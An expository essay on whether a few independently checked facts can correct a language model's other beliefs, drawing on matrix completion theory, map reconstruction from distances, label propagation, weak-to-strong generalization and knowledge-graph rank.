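# Do a language model's beliefs have enough structure for a few checked facts to correct the rest?

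## Correcting many beliefs by checking a few

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask these models far more questions than anyone can check, and some of the answers are hard to check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that returns a yes or a no for each of many laws. An expert could check the answers by reading the documents carefully, but this is far too expensive for what may be a single training label. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks where no single expert knows enough to verify a whole answer, and a specialist can at best rule some answers out.

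Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which means supervising a system with limited human effort when the system may be better at the task than its supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. One alternative is to have a second model check the first. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) finds that a model of the same size from a different family detects errors as well as a much stronger model does. But *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* points out that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead designs the exchange between person and model so that a few human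 judgments are enough to catch a wrong claim. This saves effort within one answer, but each new answer needs its own judgments.

Sparse anchoring is the proposal to check a few of a model's claims independently of the model, then use the relations between claims to determine which of the others are true. The checked claims are called anchors. A model's belief is the answer it gives, or internally represents, fairly consistently when asked whether a statement is true. Calling this a belief does not imply that the model is conscious.

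The proposal depends on the errors having a common cause. Suppose a clerk copies forty train times from a timetable but forgets that the clocks have changed, so every time is an hour early. A colleague who checks three of them finds the same error each time and can reasonably correct the other thirty-seven without looking them up. If the clerk had remembered the clock change but made ten separate copying slips, three checks might catch one slip or none, and they wouldn't show where the others were.

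### Filling in a table from a few of its entries

Matrix completion makes this dependence exact. It means working out the missing entries in a matrix, or table of numbers, from the known ones. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) introduces the problem with a partly completed survey, in which each row is a person, each column is a question, and many cells are empty. Without further information, nobody can work out the missing entries, because an empty cell could hold any number. The task becomes possible when the table has structure, and a multiplication table has about the simplest kind.

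Each entry in the table below is the product of its row's factor and its column's factor. Someone trying to complete the table knows this rule but does not know the factors' values.

| | Column factor 2 | Column factor 3 | Column factor 4 | Column factor 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row factor 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Row factor 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Row factor 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Row factor 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 35 |

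Suppose the solver sees only the first row (2, 3, 4, 7) and the first column (2, 4, 6, 10), which together contain seven of the sixteen entries. The entry in the third row and fourth column must be to 6 as 7 is to 2, so it is 6 × 7 / 2 = 21. The same rule gives the other eight missing entries.

Any two-by-two block with three known entries can be used to find the fourth in this way, as long as the entry that the solver divides by is not zero. The seven entries can also form a staircase from the top left corner to the bottom right instead of a cross, because each newly filled cell gives another block the third known entry it needs.

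The table has four row factors and four column factors, but doubling every row factor and halving every column factor leaves all the products unchanged. Only seven of the eight numbers are therefore free, so the minimum is seven. For any table of this kind, the minimum is the number of rows plus the number of columns, minus one.

### Too many patterns

The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to reproduce every row. In the multiplication table, every row is a multiple of (2, 3, 4, 7), so the rank is 1. A table of rank 2 is the sum of two multiplication tables, and the solver doesn't see either one separately.

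Take a second multiplication table with row factors 0, 1, 1, 2 and column factors 0, 1, 2, 1, and add it to the first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Row 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| Row 4 | 10 | 17 | 24 | 37 |

The first row and first column are the same as before. A solver who sees those seven entries and assumes a single pattern will reconstruct the earlier table and get all nine of the remaining entries wrong. The solver can't detect the mistake from the seven entries, because any seven nonzero numbers in one row and one column fit some multiplication table. An eighth check would reveal it. In the third row and fourth column, for example, the rule predicts 21 but the entry is 22. The solver therefore needs checks both to fix the unknown factors and to test the assumption about rank. A solver who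 uses them all to fix the factors can't tell if the assumption is false.

With the right assumption and more entries, recovery works again. Candès and Recht count (2n − r)r free numbers in an n by n table of rank r. For n = 4 that is 7 at rank 1, 12 at rank 2, 15 at rank 3 and 16 at rank 4, where no entry can be inferred from the others. They also give a short formula that computes the whole table from exactly this many entries, those in the first r rows and the first r columns, provided that the r by r block where they overlap is invertible (at rank 1, that it is not zero). In the second table, the first two rows and columns supply twelve entries, and the formula correctly returns the other four, 14, 22, 24 and 37. The method fails if even one entry in those rows or columns is missing, and small errors in the observed values can cause large errors in the inferred ones.

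### A pattern in one cell

Low rank alone is not enough to recover a table from some of its entries. A table with a 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else has rank 1, but the only way to learn about the 1 is to look at that cell. Candès and Recht observe that a random sample of 90 per cent of the cells in such a table will contain only zeros one time in ten.

The same thing can happen in a table that otherwise follows the pattern. Suppose the last entry of the first multiplication table reads 36 instead of 35. The table now has rank 2, since it is the sum of the old pattern and a second pattern in a single cell. After the first seven checks, a random eighth has a one in nine chance of finding the misprint. In a table with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, the first random check outside the cross would have about a one in a million chance.

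The coherence number measures how far a table is from this bad case. Write U for the space that the table's columns span, e_i for the list of n numbers that has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and P_U e_i for the projection of that list onto U, meaning the nearest point to it in U. Candès and Recht define

μ(U) = (n/r) max_i ‖P_U e_i‖²

where the maximum runs over all n rows. The number is 1 when the patterns are spread evenly over the rows, and n/r, its largest possible value, when some combination of them sits entirely in one row. At rank 1 the formula reduces to n times the largest squared row factor, divided by the sum of the squared row factors. For the factors 1, 2, 3 and 5 this is 4 × 25/39, or about 2.6. For the table with a single 1 it is 4, the maximum. The misprinted table is also at its maximum, which at rank 2 is 4/2 = 2, although its main pattern is as well spread as before.

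The same calculation applies to the row space, and both numbers have to be low. A table with one full row and zeros elsewhere may have perfectly even column factors, but it still can't be recovered without seeing nearly all of it. Mathematicians call a table with low coherence numbers "incoherent", meaning that its patterns spread over many rows and columns, which makes it easier to recover. The term doesn't mean that the table's entries contradict each other.

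### Observations that do not connect

The third way to fail is to have enough entries but in the wrong places. Suppose the solver has only the top left quarter of the first multiplication table (2, 3, 4, 6) and the bottom right quarter (12, 21, 20, 35). These eight entries are one more than the minimum, and each quarter is sound on its own, but nothing fixes the scale of one quarter relative to the other. Multiplying the last two row factors by 10 and dividing the last two column factors by 10 leaves all eight entries unchanged, but it changes the 6 at the start of the third row to 60 and the 7 at the end of the first row to 0.7.

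The observed entries can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each row and each column, and a line joining a row to a column whenever the solver has seen the entry where they cross. The entries are connected if every point can be reached from every other along these lines. Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021) show in *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization* that the observed entries of a rank-1 table without zeros determine the whole table if and only if they are connected. Singer and Cucuringu (2009) show in *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* that the smallest arrangement that meets this condition is a tree, a connected graph with no closed loops. A tree on eight points has seven lines, which matches the earlier count. In the example of the two quarters, one more entry from either unseen quarter would connect the two observed quarters and determine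 the whole table.

At higher rank, the positions of the observed entries matter more. Király and Tomioka (2012), in *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, prove that recovery needs at least r observed entries in every row and column, as well as enough entries in total. They also prove that, from rank 2 upwards, no incomplete set of observations recovers every table of that rank. If all the columns but one use fewer patterns than the rank allows, the remaining column can use the spare pattern, so a missing cell in it could hold any value. Guarantees at higher rank therefore hold for almost all tables, or for tables that meet a condition such as incoherence, and the solver usually cannot confirm from the observed entries that its table is one of them.

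### How small a fraction is enough

So far the solver has chosen which positions to look at, but the standard guarantees assume random positions and a particular method of solving. Searching for the lowest-rank table that fits the observations would take too much computation at any useful size. Candès and Recht instead pick the fitting table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the strengths of its patterns. They prove that, for incoherent tables whose rank is not too large, this method recovers every entry exactly, with high probability, from on the order of n^1.2 r log n random entries.

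Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, reduced the requirement to the order of μrn log² n, where μ also covers a second, related condition on how evenly the patterns combine. *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion* (2013) then removed the second condition. The requirement can't fall much further, because Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, show that a random table of rank r needs on the order of nr log n entries whatever the method. Part of the reason is that a row or column with no observed entries can't be recovered, and random draws take a long time to hit the last few rows and columns. More recent work has mostly looked for faster algorithms. *Near-Optimal Nonconvex Matrix Completion* (2026) still describes a bound of this form as optimal in μ, n and r, up to logarithmic factors.

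The required number of entries grows slightly faster than n, while the table grows as n². Taking μ = 2 and r = 5, and setting the unknown constant in μrn log n to 1, gives a sense of scale:

| Rows and columns | Entries in the table | Entries needed, roughly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 4,600 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 69,000 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 920,000 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 11,500,000 | 0.1% |

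Anchoring is "sparse" only in the sense of the last column, where the share of entries that need checking becomes tiny as the table grows. The number of checks still rises, and nothing in this theory implies that a small, fixed number could correct an arbitrarily large table. The shrinking share is encouraging, and *Matrix Completion Survey* (2025) makes the same point by saying that larger tables should be easier to complete when the rank and the observed share are fixed.

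The proven constants are also much larger than 1. Recht gives an explicit factor of 32, and with the same μ and r, his theorem requires more entries than the table contains unless the table has more than about 90,000 rows and columns. Candès and Recht report that the method works well in numerical experiments, so the size of the constant probably comes more from the proof than from the difficulty of the problem. The theorems are therefore better evidence about how the number of checks grows than about how many a particular table needs.

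### From tables to language models

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from those activations.

Probes and other signals of correctness are often scored by AUROC, the chance that the signal rates a random true item above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which can change its answers well beyond those examples. A persona is a described or implied character whose views the model expresses. For example, a model that answers as a medieval physician may answer questions about blood differently than it does by default.

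A model's answers can be arranged in rows and columns, like the survey that Candès and Recht began with, but so can any set of numbers, including forty train times with ten unrelated errors. Sparse anchoring also requires that a few patterns account for the table, that those patterns spread across many entries, and that the checked entries link the rows and columns. Each condition has a counterpart for beliefs, but a model's beliefs may not meet them.

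## What rank, incoherence and connectedness mean for beliefs

Suppose someone asks a language model whether each of n statements is true. Let t be the list of correct answers, with a 1 for each true statement and a 0 for each false one. Let b be the model's beliefs in the same form. The error pattern, e, has a 1 wherever b and t differ and a 0 wherever they agree. For example, if t is 1 0 1 1 0 and b is 1 1 1 0 0, then e is 0 1 0 1 0.

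We can recover t by flipping the answers in b that e marks. We get b from the model, so correcting the model means finding e, and each anchor reveals one entry of e.

A model's answers to n statements have 2^n possible error patterns. If all of them remain possible after the model has answered, checking one statement reveals nothing about the others. Anchoring therefore needs the model's answers to leave only a small set of possible error patterns, and those patterns must differ from each other in many places. For example, if the model has made at most one mistake, only n + 1 patterns are possible, but a checker may need all n checks to find the right one because any two patterns differ in at most two places.

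A few checks are enough when the family of patterns is small and any two differ on a large share of the statements. For example, if there are 1,024 patterns and any two differ on at least a tenth of the statements, a random check has at most a 0.9 chance of failing to distinguish the true pattern from a given rival. The chance that any of the 1,023 rivals still fits after k checks is therefore at most 1,023 × 0.9^k. This falls below 5 per cent at k = 95, regardless of the number of statements.

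Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, prove a related result that doesn't need a fixed list of patterns. They measure how many bits it takes to describe a whole set of answers, using a code based on a pretrained language model, so that answers which are easy to predict from one another get short descriptions. If a set of answers takes L bits and someone checks N of them at random, then with probability 1 − δ its accuracy on the checked answers differs from its accuracy on all of them by at most

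√((2L + 1.44 + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

For L = 100 and δ = 0.05, a margin of ten percentage points requires about 10,300 checks. The bound is loose, but it shows that the number of checks grows in proportion to L and that the number of statements affects it only through L. The code can also take the model's answers as given, and then L only has to cover the corrections.

Tidy beliefs are not enough for a few checked facts to correct the rest, because the errors can still be disorderly. A model that answers "true" to everything has the tidiest possible beliefs, but it is wrong wherever a statement is false, so its errors are as disorderly as the truth. Errors can also be orderly when the beliefs and the truth are not, as with the clerk's forty train times, which were all wrong by one hour. When the beliefs and the truth both have structure, the errors do too. If the truth and the beliefs form tables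 of rank r and s, the difference between the tables has rank at most r + s.

### Reading and correcting

We can use a few labels to read a model's beliefs or to correct them. Reading means finding which internal signal is the model's own judgment of truth. This takes some work because the model's activations also reflect other properties of a statement, such as how common its wording is or whether a particular persona would agree with it. Correcting means finding where the model's judgment is wrong.

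Suppose a model's judgment is right on 900 of 1,000 statements. Someone who reads it perfectly still ends up with 100 errors.

Reading a model's beliefs can require very few labels. Suppose a researcher has found a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones with 100 errors in 1,000, but doesn't know which end means "true". Checking three random statements and going with the majority identifies the right end 97 per cent of the time. On average, those three checks find 0.3 of the 100 errors.

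Reading can still improve the score a lot. If the model had been answering in the voice of a persona and getting only 600 statements right, using three labels to read the model's own judgment would raise the score to 900. A method would have to score above 900 to show that the model's errors are connected.

### A map of 100 cities

To see which mistakes a few checks can fix, suppose a model has beliefs about the distances between 100 cities on a flat map. There are 4,950 distances, but two coordinates for each city, 200 numbers in all, are enough to calculate them. Sliding the map (two numbers) or turning it (one number) doesn't change any distance, so the distances have only 200 − 3 = 197 degrees of freedom. The entries here are numbers, so the error pattern is a list of differences between believed and true distances instead of a list of 0s and 1s.

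Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015) show in *Euclidean Distance Matrices* that a table of squared distances between points on a plane has rank at most 4, however many points there are. A general 100 by 100 table of rank 4 takes 784 independent numbers to specify. They count 294 if the table is also symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, and the geometry of the plane reduces this to 197. Rank alone therefore overstates how many checks a map of the points needs.

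Counting distances is not enough to show that they determine a single map. For points with no special alignment, a well-chosen set of 197 distances stops the map from bending, but part of it may still fit equally well when flipped over. Ruling out every alternative takes at least 198 distances. The map must also hold its shape when any one distance is removed and stay connected when any two cities are removed. Jackson and Jordán (2008) survey these conditions in *Graph theoretic techniques in the analysis of uniquely localizable sensor networks*.

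Suppose the model has the relative map right but has slid, turned or mirrored the whole map. All 4,950 distances would still be correct, so checking them would never reveal that the positions are wrong. Anchors therefore have to be facts that the relations leave open, such as positions.

Three known positions are enough to fix the map. If only one city's position is known, the map can still rotate around that city. A second known position prevents the rotation, but the map could still be a mirror image, reflected in the line through the two cities. The position of a third city off that line determines which version is correct.

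Dokmanić and colleagues describe a simple way to make the correction. It shifts the model's map so that the average of its positions for the anchor cities matches the anchors' actual average, finds the rotation or reflection that fits the anchors best, and applies the same changes to every other city. They demonstrate the geometry with train times between five Swiss cities. Train times only roughly reflect distances, but after rotation and scaling, the reconstructed map fits the real one closely.

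The three anchors supply six numbers. Determining the slide and the turn takes only three, plus one yes-or-no choice for the mirror image. The other three can test whether the relative map is right, since the distances between the anchors have to match the model's. A match is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the other 97 cities are in the right places.

### When every city is wrong independently

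Suppose instead that the model has misplaced each city by its own distance and in its own direction. The answers still describe a possible map, so they do not contradict each other, and the table of squared distances still has rank 4. But describing the errors in position now takes 200 numbers, which is the counterpart of high rank for beliefs. A known position corrects only that city, so the checker needs all 100.

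Someone who only cares about distances is better off, because about 200 well-chosen true distances, or 4 per cent of the total, would be enough to rebuild the relative map. But so few are enough only because of the structure of the true distances, and the model's beliefs add nothing.

If the model had instead made a separate error in each of the 4,950 distances, its answers would not fit any map. A computer could find the map that comes closest to all of them, which would average out much of the error without checking any distance against the truth. Dokmanić and colleagues say this redundancy among the distances makes it possible to clean up noisy ones. Disorderly errors can therefore be easier to deal with than orderly ones, as long as they break rules that true answers must satisfy, because the inconsistency can expose them. Anchors are still needed to correct errors that break no rule.

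### One misplaced city

Suppose the model has 99 cities right and one wrong. Ninety-nine of the distances, or 2 per cent, involve that city. A checker who draws 50 distances at random has about a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) of drawing none of those 99, and it takes about 150 draws to bring the chance below 5 per cent.

Low rank doesn't help here. Subtracting the true squared distances from the model's leaves a table that is zero outside one row and one column. It has rank 2, but its coherence number is 100/2 = 50, the highest possible at that rank, because one of its patterns is zero for every city but one. For beliefs, incoherence means that each underlying mistake affects many of the statements someone might check.

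A checker who expects mistakes to take the form of misplaced cities can do better than drawing distances at random. Fifty distances can pair off all 100 cities, so if one city is misplaced, one of those distances will be wrong unless the city happens to be the right distance from its partner. Checking the distance between one city in that pair and a third city will usually show which of the two is misplaced. Its true distances from three other cities, not all on one line, then give its position. *Network Localization by Shadow Edges* (2012) describes this last step, called trilateration, as an easy way to build up a whole network one point at a time. Pairing the cities raises the chance that fifty checks will catch the mistake from 64 per cent to near certainty, but only because the checker knew what form the mistake would take.

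The misplaced city is also an example of a consistent falsehood, a set of false answers that contradict neither each other nor any constraint applied to them. The 99 wrong distances are consistent with each other and with the other 4,851, so comparing the answers cannot reveal the error.

Qiu and colleagues discuss the objection that a search for the most mutually predictable set of answers might settle on a conspiracy theory, if the theory is consistent enough. They reply that the search relies on a pretrained model, so a theory that contradicts what the model learned in training will score badly. This is a good answer for falsehoods that most of the training text contradicts, but not for mistakes that the text repeats. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether the available signals can single out one best set of answers.

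### Two continents

Suppose the cities lie on two continents, 50 on each, and nobody knows the distance between any city on one and any city on the other. The 2,450 distances within the continents determine 97 numbers for each continent, or 194 in total. The whole map needs 197, and the missing three give the position and angle of one continent relative to the other. Either continent could also be replaced by its mirror image without changing any of the known distances.

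Three known positions on one continent fix that continent in place but not the other, so the other needs three of its own. Known distances between the continents could replace some of these positions. Three distances can be enough to stop the continents from moving relative to each other, but by Jackson and Jordán's conditions, at least four are needed to leave only one possible arrangement.

The same reasoning gives a rule for true and false statements. In a constraint graph, each statement is a point, and a link joins two statements when the truth of one bears on the truth of the other. Suppose for now that every link means either that the two statements have the same truth value or that they have opposite ones. A component is a group of statements that link to each other but to nothing outside the group. One anchor in a component determines the truth values of its neighbours, then of their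 neighbours, and so on through the whole component. Without an anchor, flipping every truth value in the component still satisfies every link, so two complete sets of answers remain possible.

If the statements form k components, there are 2^k possible sets of answers, and finding the right one takes exactly k anchors, one in each component. A thousand statements therefore need 12 anchors if they form 12 components, and a thousand if none of them are linked.

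A checker could replace some of these anchors with the model's own beliefs by choosing, in each component, whichever of the two possibilities agrees with more of the model's answers. This would work where most of those answers are right, but would lock in the error elsewhere. In a related warning, Qiu and colleagues conclude that making answers consistent on questions unrelated to the labelled examples can do arbitrarily large harm to accuracy.

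Even when the graph is fully known, choosing the anchors can be hard. In *Uniquely Localizable Networks with Few Anchors*, Fekete and Jordán (2006) look for the smallest set of known positions, or anchors, that determines a whole map, given which distances are available. One of their examples has six points and needs four anchors. They give a fast method that never uses more than three times the minimum, but leave open whether any fast method always finds the minimum.

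### Counting the patterns that matter

Real tables contain noise, and a little noise in every cell is enough to give a table full rank. Effective dimension is a more forgiving measure, a count of the patterns that carry most of the variation. Suppose a researcher asks many models for the coordinates of the 100 cities and records the errors. A standard calculation splits the variation in those errors into independent patterns and gives each pattern an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variation it carries. The participation ratio is

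(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

If m patterns carry equal variation and the rest carry none, the ratio is m. If one eigenvalue is 90 and ten others are 1 each, the rank is 11 but the ratio is 100² / 8,110, or about 1.2.

The ratio can give too favourable an impression. Suppose each model's whole map is shifted by a random amount east and a random amount north, and each city also has its own independent error, typically 1 km in each coordinate. The table below shows the result for shifts of different typical sizes.

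| Typical slide | Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Share of variation due to the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | two of 10,001 and 198 of 1 | 2.0 | 99% |
| 3 km | two of 901 and 198 of 1 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1 km | two of 101 and 198 of 1 | 7.8 | 50% |
| None | 200 of 1 | 200 | 0% |

The exact rank is 200 in every row. The third row's ratio of 7.8 out of a possible 200 is low enough to suggest strong structure, even though half of the variation comes from independent errors that no small set of anchors could remove. A low ratio shows that a few patterns are large, but the remainder can still be too large to ignore. A rare mistake, such as one misplaced city, barely affects the ratio.

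### How labels spread, and why weak links matter

The links in the two-continents example were certain, but most relations between beliefs hold only most of the time. Label propagation is a common method for handling such relations. It fixes each anchor at 1 for true or 0 for false, then repeatedly sets every other statement to the average of its neighbours' values until the values stop changing.

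Suppose there are two groups of ten statements, with every statement linked to all the others in its group and a single link joining the groups. One group has a true anchor and the other has a false anchor, both away from the joining link. The values settle above 0.85 in the group with the true anchor and below 0.15 in the other, which is a sensible result. Without the false anchor, all twenty values rise to 1. The ten values in the group without an anchor then depend on the single joining link, but the final values don't show this.

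Long chains are unreliable too. If each link flips a true/false label one time in ten, the label is right only 55 per cent of the time after ten links. Independent routes between the same statements help, because a majority vote across them can correct an error from one bad link.

Parts of a map can also be weakly connected. *Robust Component-based Network Localization with Noisy Range Measurements* (2018) considers maps in which the only points joining two parts lie nearly on a straight line. One part can then be mistakenly reflected across the line, because the reflection changes the distances so little that measurement noise can hide it.

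Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out how many links between examples are needed for correct labels to fix wrong ones. In their setting, a weak "teacher" labels many examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger "student" model trains on those labels. Two examples are neighbours if they are similar by some chosen measure, such as being paraphrases. If the student usually gives neighbours the same label, it can't copy a wrong label without also disagreeing with the correct labels nearby.

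This works only if the correct and incorrect labels have enough contact, which Lang and colleagues express as an expansion condition. Take any set of correctly labelled examples that the student could produce and that is not too small. The share of wrongly labelled examples with a neighbour in the set must be more than c times the set's own share of the correctly labelled examples. If the student is fully consistent between neighbours and stays close enough to the teacher's labels, then

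true error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half. When c is 0, this is no better than adding the two error rates together. When c is above 2/3, the student's true error has to be lower than its rate of disagreement with the teacher.

They tested this on film reviews, using a crude teacher that only compared how often the words "incredible" and "horrible" appeared. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model's representation of the text. On negative reviews, the measured c was 0.85, the teacher's error rate was 11 per cent, and the student's was 4 per cent in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews, c was 0.50, the teacher's error rate was 33 per cent, and the student's was 35 per cent in its worst run. The student improved on the teacher only where expansion was high, although one task with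 two classes is weak evidence for a general rule.

The basic condition counts a neighbour even when the link to it carries almost no weight. This matters for anchoring because a student that usually treats neighbours alike can treat them differently on exactly those links. Lang and colleagues therefore define robust expansion, which requires the neighbourhood to remain large even when a small share of the total link weight is ignored.

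Like the teacher's labels, a language model's beliefs are numerous and most may be right. Expansion is the condition under which the correct beliefs could repair the others without any anchors. It fails when false beliefs are consistent with each other and far from any correct ones. For example, if a model has shifted every event of an obscure dynasty by a century, the neighbours of each wrong date are other wrong dates, and no correct belief is close enough to repair them.

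### Where beliefs differ from a map

Exact rank is a poor guide to structure in tables of true and false answers, because converting numbers such as distances to true or false can hide their structure. For example, if the 100 cities are numbered from south to north, the differences in latitude between them form a table of rank 2. The table for the statements "city i is at least as far north as city j", with 1 for true and 0 for false, has a 1 on and below the diagonal and a 0 everywhere above it, and its rank is 100. Yet the participation ratio of its squared singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern, is only about 1.5.

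Many constraints between beliefs are also logical rules that work in one direction. If something is a dog, it is an animal, but it can be an animal without being a dog. An anchor can therefore settle many other beliefs or none, depending on which belief it fixes, so one anchor per component is no longer always enough. Some components may need no anchor, because the rules alone allow only one set of answers.

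*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built around constraints of this kind. The system stores a model's answers, the model's confidence in each, and 2,612 weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A solver then looks for the set of answers with the smallest total penalty, counting a penalty for each rule broken and each of the model's answers overturned.

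Suppose the model is 0.9 confident that a swallow is a bird and 0.6 confident that it is a fish, and that being both carries a penalty of 1 or more. The repair with the smallest penalty, 0.6, is to reject the belief that the swallow is a fish. If the two confidences were swapped, the solver would keep that belief and reject the other, and the result would be just as consistent.

To create an answer key, Kassner and colleagues hand-labelled only the facts that no other fact in the graph implied, then used the rules to fill in other labels, giving 12,525 labelled facts about 85 animals and plants. They call these labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions. Each rule relates facts about a single animal or plant, so the graph has at least 85 components, and checking a fact about poodles can't correct beliefs about swallows through these rules.

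Finally, the share of the table that is wrong or needs checking depends on which statements we include. The cities on a map determine which distances to list, but there is no natural list of everything a model might believe. On a map of 100 cities, misplacing one makes 2 per cent of the distances wrong, 1 per cent of the positions and none of the populations. Adding a thousand paraphrases of one statement lowers the share that needs checking without making the model any easier to correct. Adding facts that no other fact predicts raises that share, because each is a separate component.

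## Which kinds of fact can be inferred from other facts

A checked fact can correct a belief about another fact in two ways. It may make the other fact more or less likely to be true, or the model may have got both wrong for the same reason, as when a clerk writes down every train time an hour too early. The first way depends only on how the facts are related in the world, and it works much better for some kinds of fact than for others.

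Researchers often record facts as a knowledge graph, a set of statements that each link a subject to an object by some relation, such as "Athens is located in Greece". Each relation makes a table, with a row for every subject, a column for every object, and a 1 wherever the statement is true. Filling the gaps in these tables is a form of matrix completion. *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* (Trouillon, Dance and colleagues, 2017) gives an easy case, in which a person's city of birth determines their country of birth. The paper also points out that being born in Athens doesn't always make someone Greek. Many inferences therefore only change how likely a fact is.

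### A thousand marriages

Knowing that two people are married is almost no help in inferring who else is married to whom. Suppose 1,000 husbands and 1,000 wives in a town paired off at random, and a checker has verified 900 of the marriages. The remaining 100 husbands and 100 wives could still be paired in 100! ways, a number with 158 digits.

Checking 900 of the 1,000 pairs rules out 900 husbands for each remaining wife. But someone who then guesses the other 100 pairs will get one right on average, the same number as someone who guesses all 1,000 without any checks.

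The same checks look far more productive if we count table entries, but almost every inferred entry shows only that two particular people are not married to each other. With wives as rows and husbands as columns, the table has 1,000,000 entries. One verified marriage settles 1,999 of them, because it puts a 0 everywhere else in that wife's row and that husband's column. Verifying 999 marriages, or 0.1 per cent of the entries, therefore settles the whole table.

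The rule that everyone has one spouse can expose some errors in a model's beliefs. If the model has swapped two women's husbands and matched everyone else correctly, checking either woman reveals her real husband, which shows that the model's match for the other woman is wrong too. But 100 random checks have only a 19 per cent chance of including either woman.

### The rank of a knowledge graph

*Reducing the Rank in Relational Factorization Models by Including Observable Patterns* (Nickel, Jiang and Tresp, 2014) works out how large a description such relations need. It studies factorization models, which give every entity (a person, place or thing) a list of numbers and calculate the truth of each statement from those lists. A model can reproduce the tables exactly only if its dimension, the length of each list, is at least as large as the tables' rank.

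Their theorem starts from a drawing of each relation, with an arrow from the subject to the object of every true statement. A strongly connected component is a group of entities in which a path of arrows leads from each member to every other, and which no further entity could join. A component is trivial if it is a single entity with no arrow to itself. Suppose there are K relations over the same entities, all recorded as exact 0s and 1s. Then

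max(c₁, …, c_K) ≤ θ ≤ d₁ + … + d_K

where c_k is the number of nontrivial strongly connected components in relation k. The rank θ can be the tensor rank, which is the smallest number of multiplication patterns that add up to the whole stack of tables. It can also be the ordinary rank of the tables laid out side by side, either by subject or by object. On the right, d_k is the smallest number of blocks that cover every arrow in relation k exactly once. A block is two separate groups with an arrow from every member of the first to every member of the second.

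The lower bound holds because each nontrivial component gives the relation's table at least one nonzero eigenvalue, and a table's rank is at least the number of its nonzero eigenvalues.

Marriage is mutual, so each couple forms its own component, and 1,000 couples need a dimension of at least 1,000. The actual rank is 2,000, because each of the 2,000 people's rows has its 1 in a different column. Now suppose the 2,000 people include 100 from each of 20 countries. The relation "has the same nationality as" then has 20 components and rank 20, if everyone counts as their own compatriot. Checking all 2,000 people's nationalities establishes 99,000 pairs of compatriots, whereas establishing the 1,000 marriages takes 1,000 checks.

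The theorem concerns the size of an exact description, and Nickel and colleagues stress that it does not concern how many examples a model needs to learn. Facts can be easy to infer even when the rank is high. If one relation repeats another, anyone who knows the first can fill in the second, but the bound is as high as for one relation alone. Similarly, because marriage is mutual, you can predict half of the marriage table from the other half, but this does not lower the table's rank.

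A low bound can also mislead. Following "is the father of" from person to person never leads back to the start, so the relation has no nontrivial components and its lower bound is 0, but its rank equals the number of fathers. As a remedy, Nickel and colleagues combined a factorization with simple rules and other visible patterns, which lowered the rank they needed and improved the predictions.

### Storing marriages in three dimensions

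A model that only has to answer yes or no can give any positive score to a true statement and any negative score to a false one, which is easier than producing exact 0s and 1s. The sign-rank of a table is the lowest rank of any table of scores with the right signs, and it can be far lower than the ordinary rank. Trouillon and colleagues give the example of the n by n identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. Its rank is n but its sign-rank is only 3, and reordering its columns turns it into the marriage table.

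A short construction shows how three dimensions can be enough. Give both members of the first couple the number 1, both members of the second couple the number 2, and so on, then score wife i with husband j at ½ − (i − j)². The score is ½ for a married couple and −½ or lower for anyone else. Multiplying it out gives

(½ − i²) × 1 + 2i × j + (−1) × j²

so each wife needs three numbers and each husband needs three, however many couples there are.

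*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) applies a more general version of this to models that multiply two lists of numbers term by term and add up the results. If no question has more than c correct answers, 2c + 1 dimensions are enough to get every sign right. For marriage, c is 1, so three dimensions are enough. Reproducing the exact distribution of answers still requires a number of dimensions at least equal to the ordinary rank minus one.

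The saving is smaller for relations with many correct answers. In FB15k-237, a standard test graph with 14,541 entities, one question has 4,364 correct answers, so the formula gives 8,729 dimensions. Badreddine and colleagues reduce this to 1,185 by ordering the entities better. They also warn that such solutions usually occupy a narrow part of the space that training searches, so they are hard to find. The marriage construction has this weakness, since changing a wife's number from 500 to 501 matches her with someone else's husband.

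The table of who married whom has low sign-rank, so it can be represented in few dimensions, but that doesn't help a checker infer the marriages. Wife 500 and her husband share a number only because they married each other, and facts about other couples can't reveal which husband has that number, except by elimination. A "no" in the table shows only that two numbers differ, so the checker needs a "yes" for nearly every couple.

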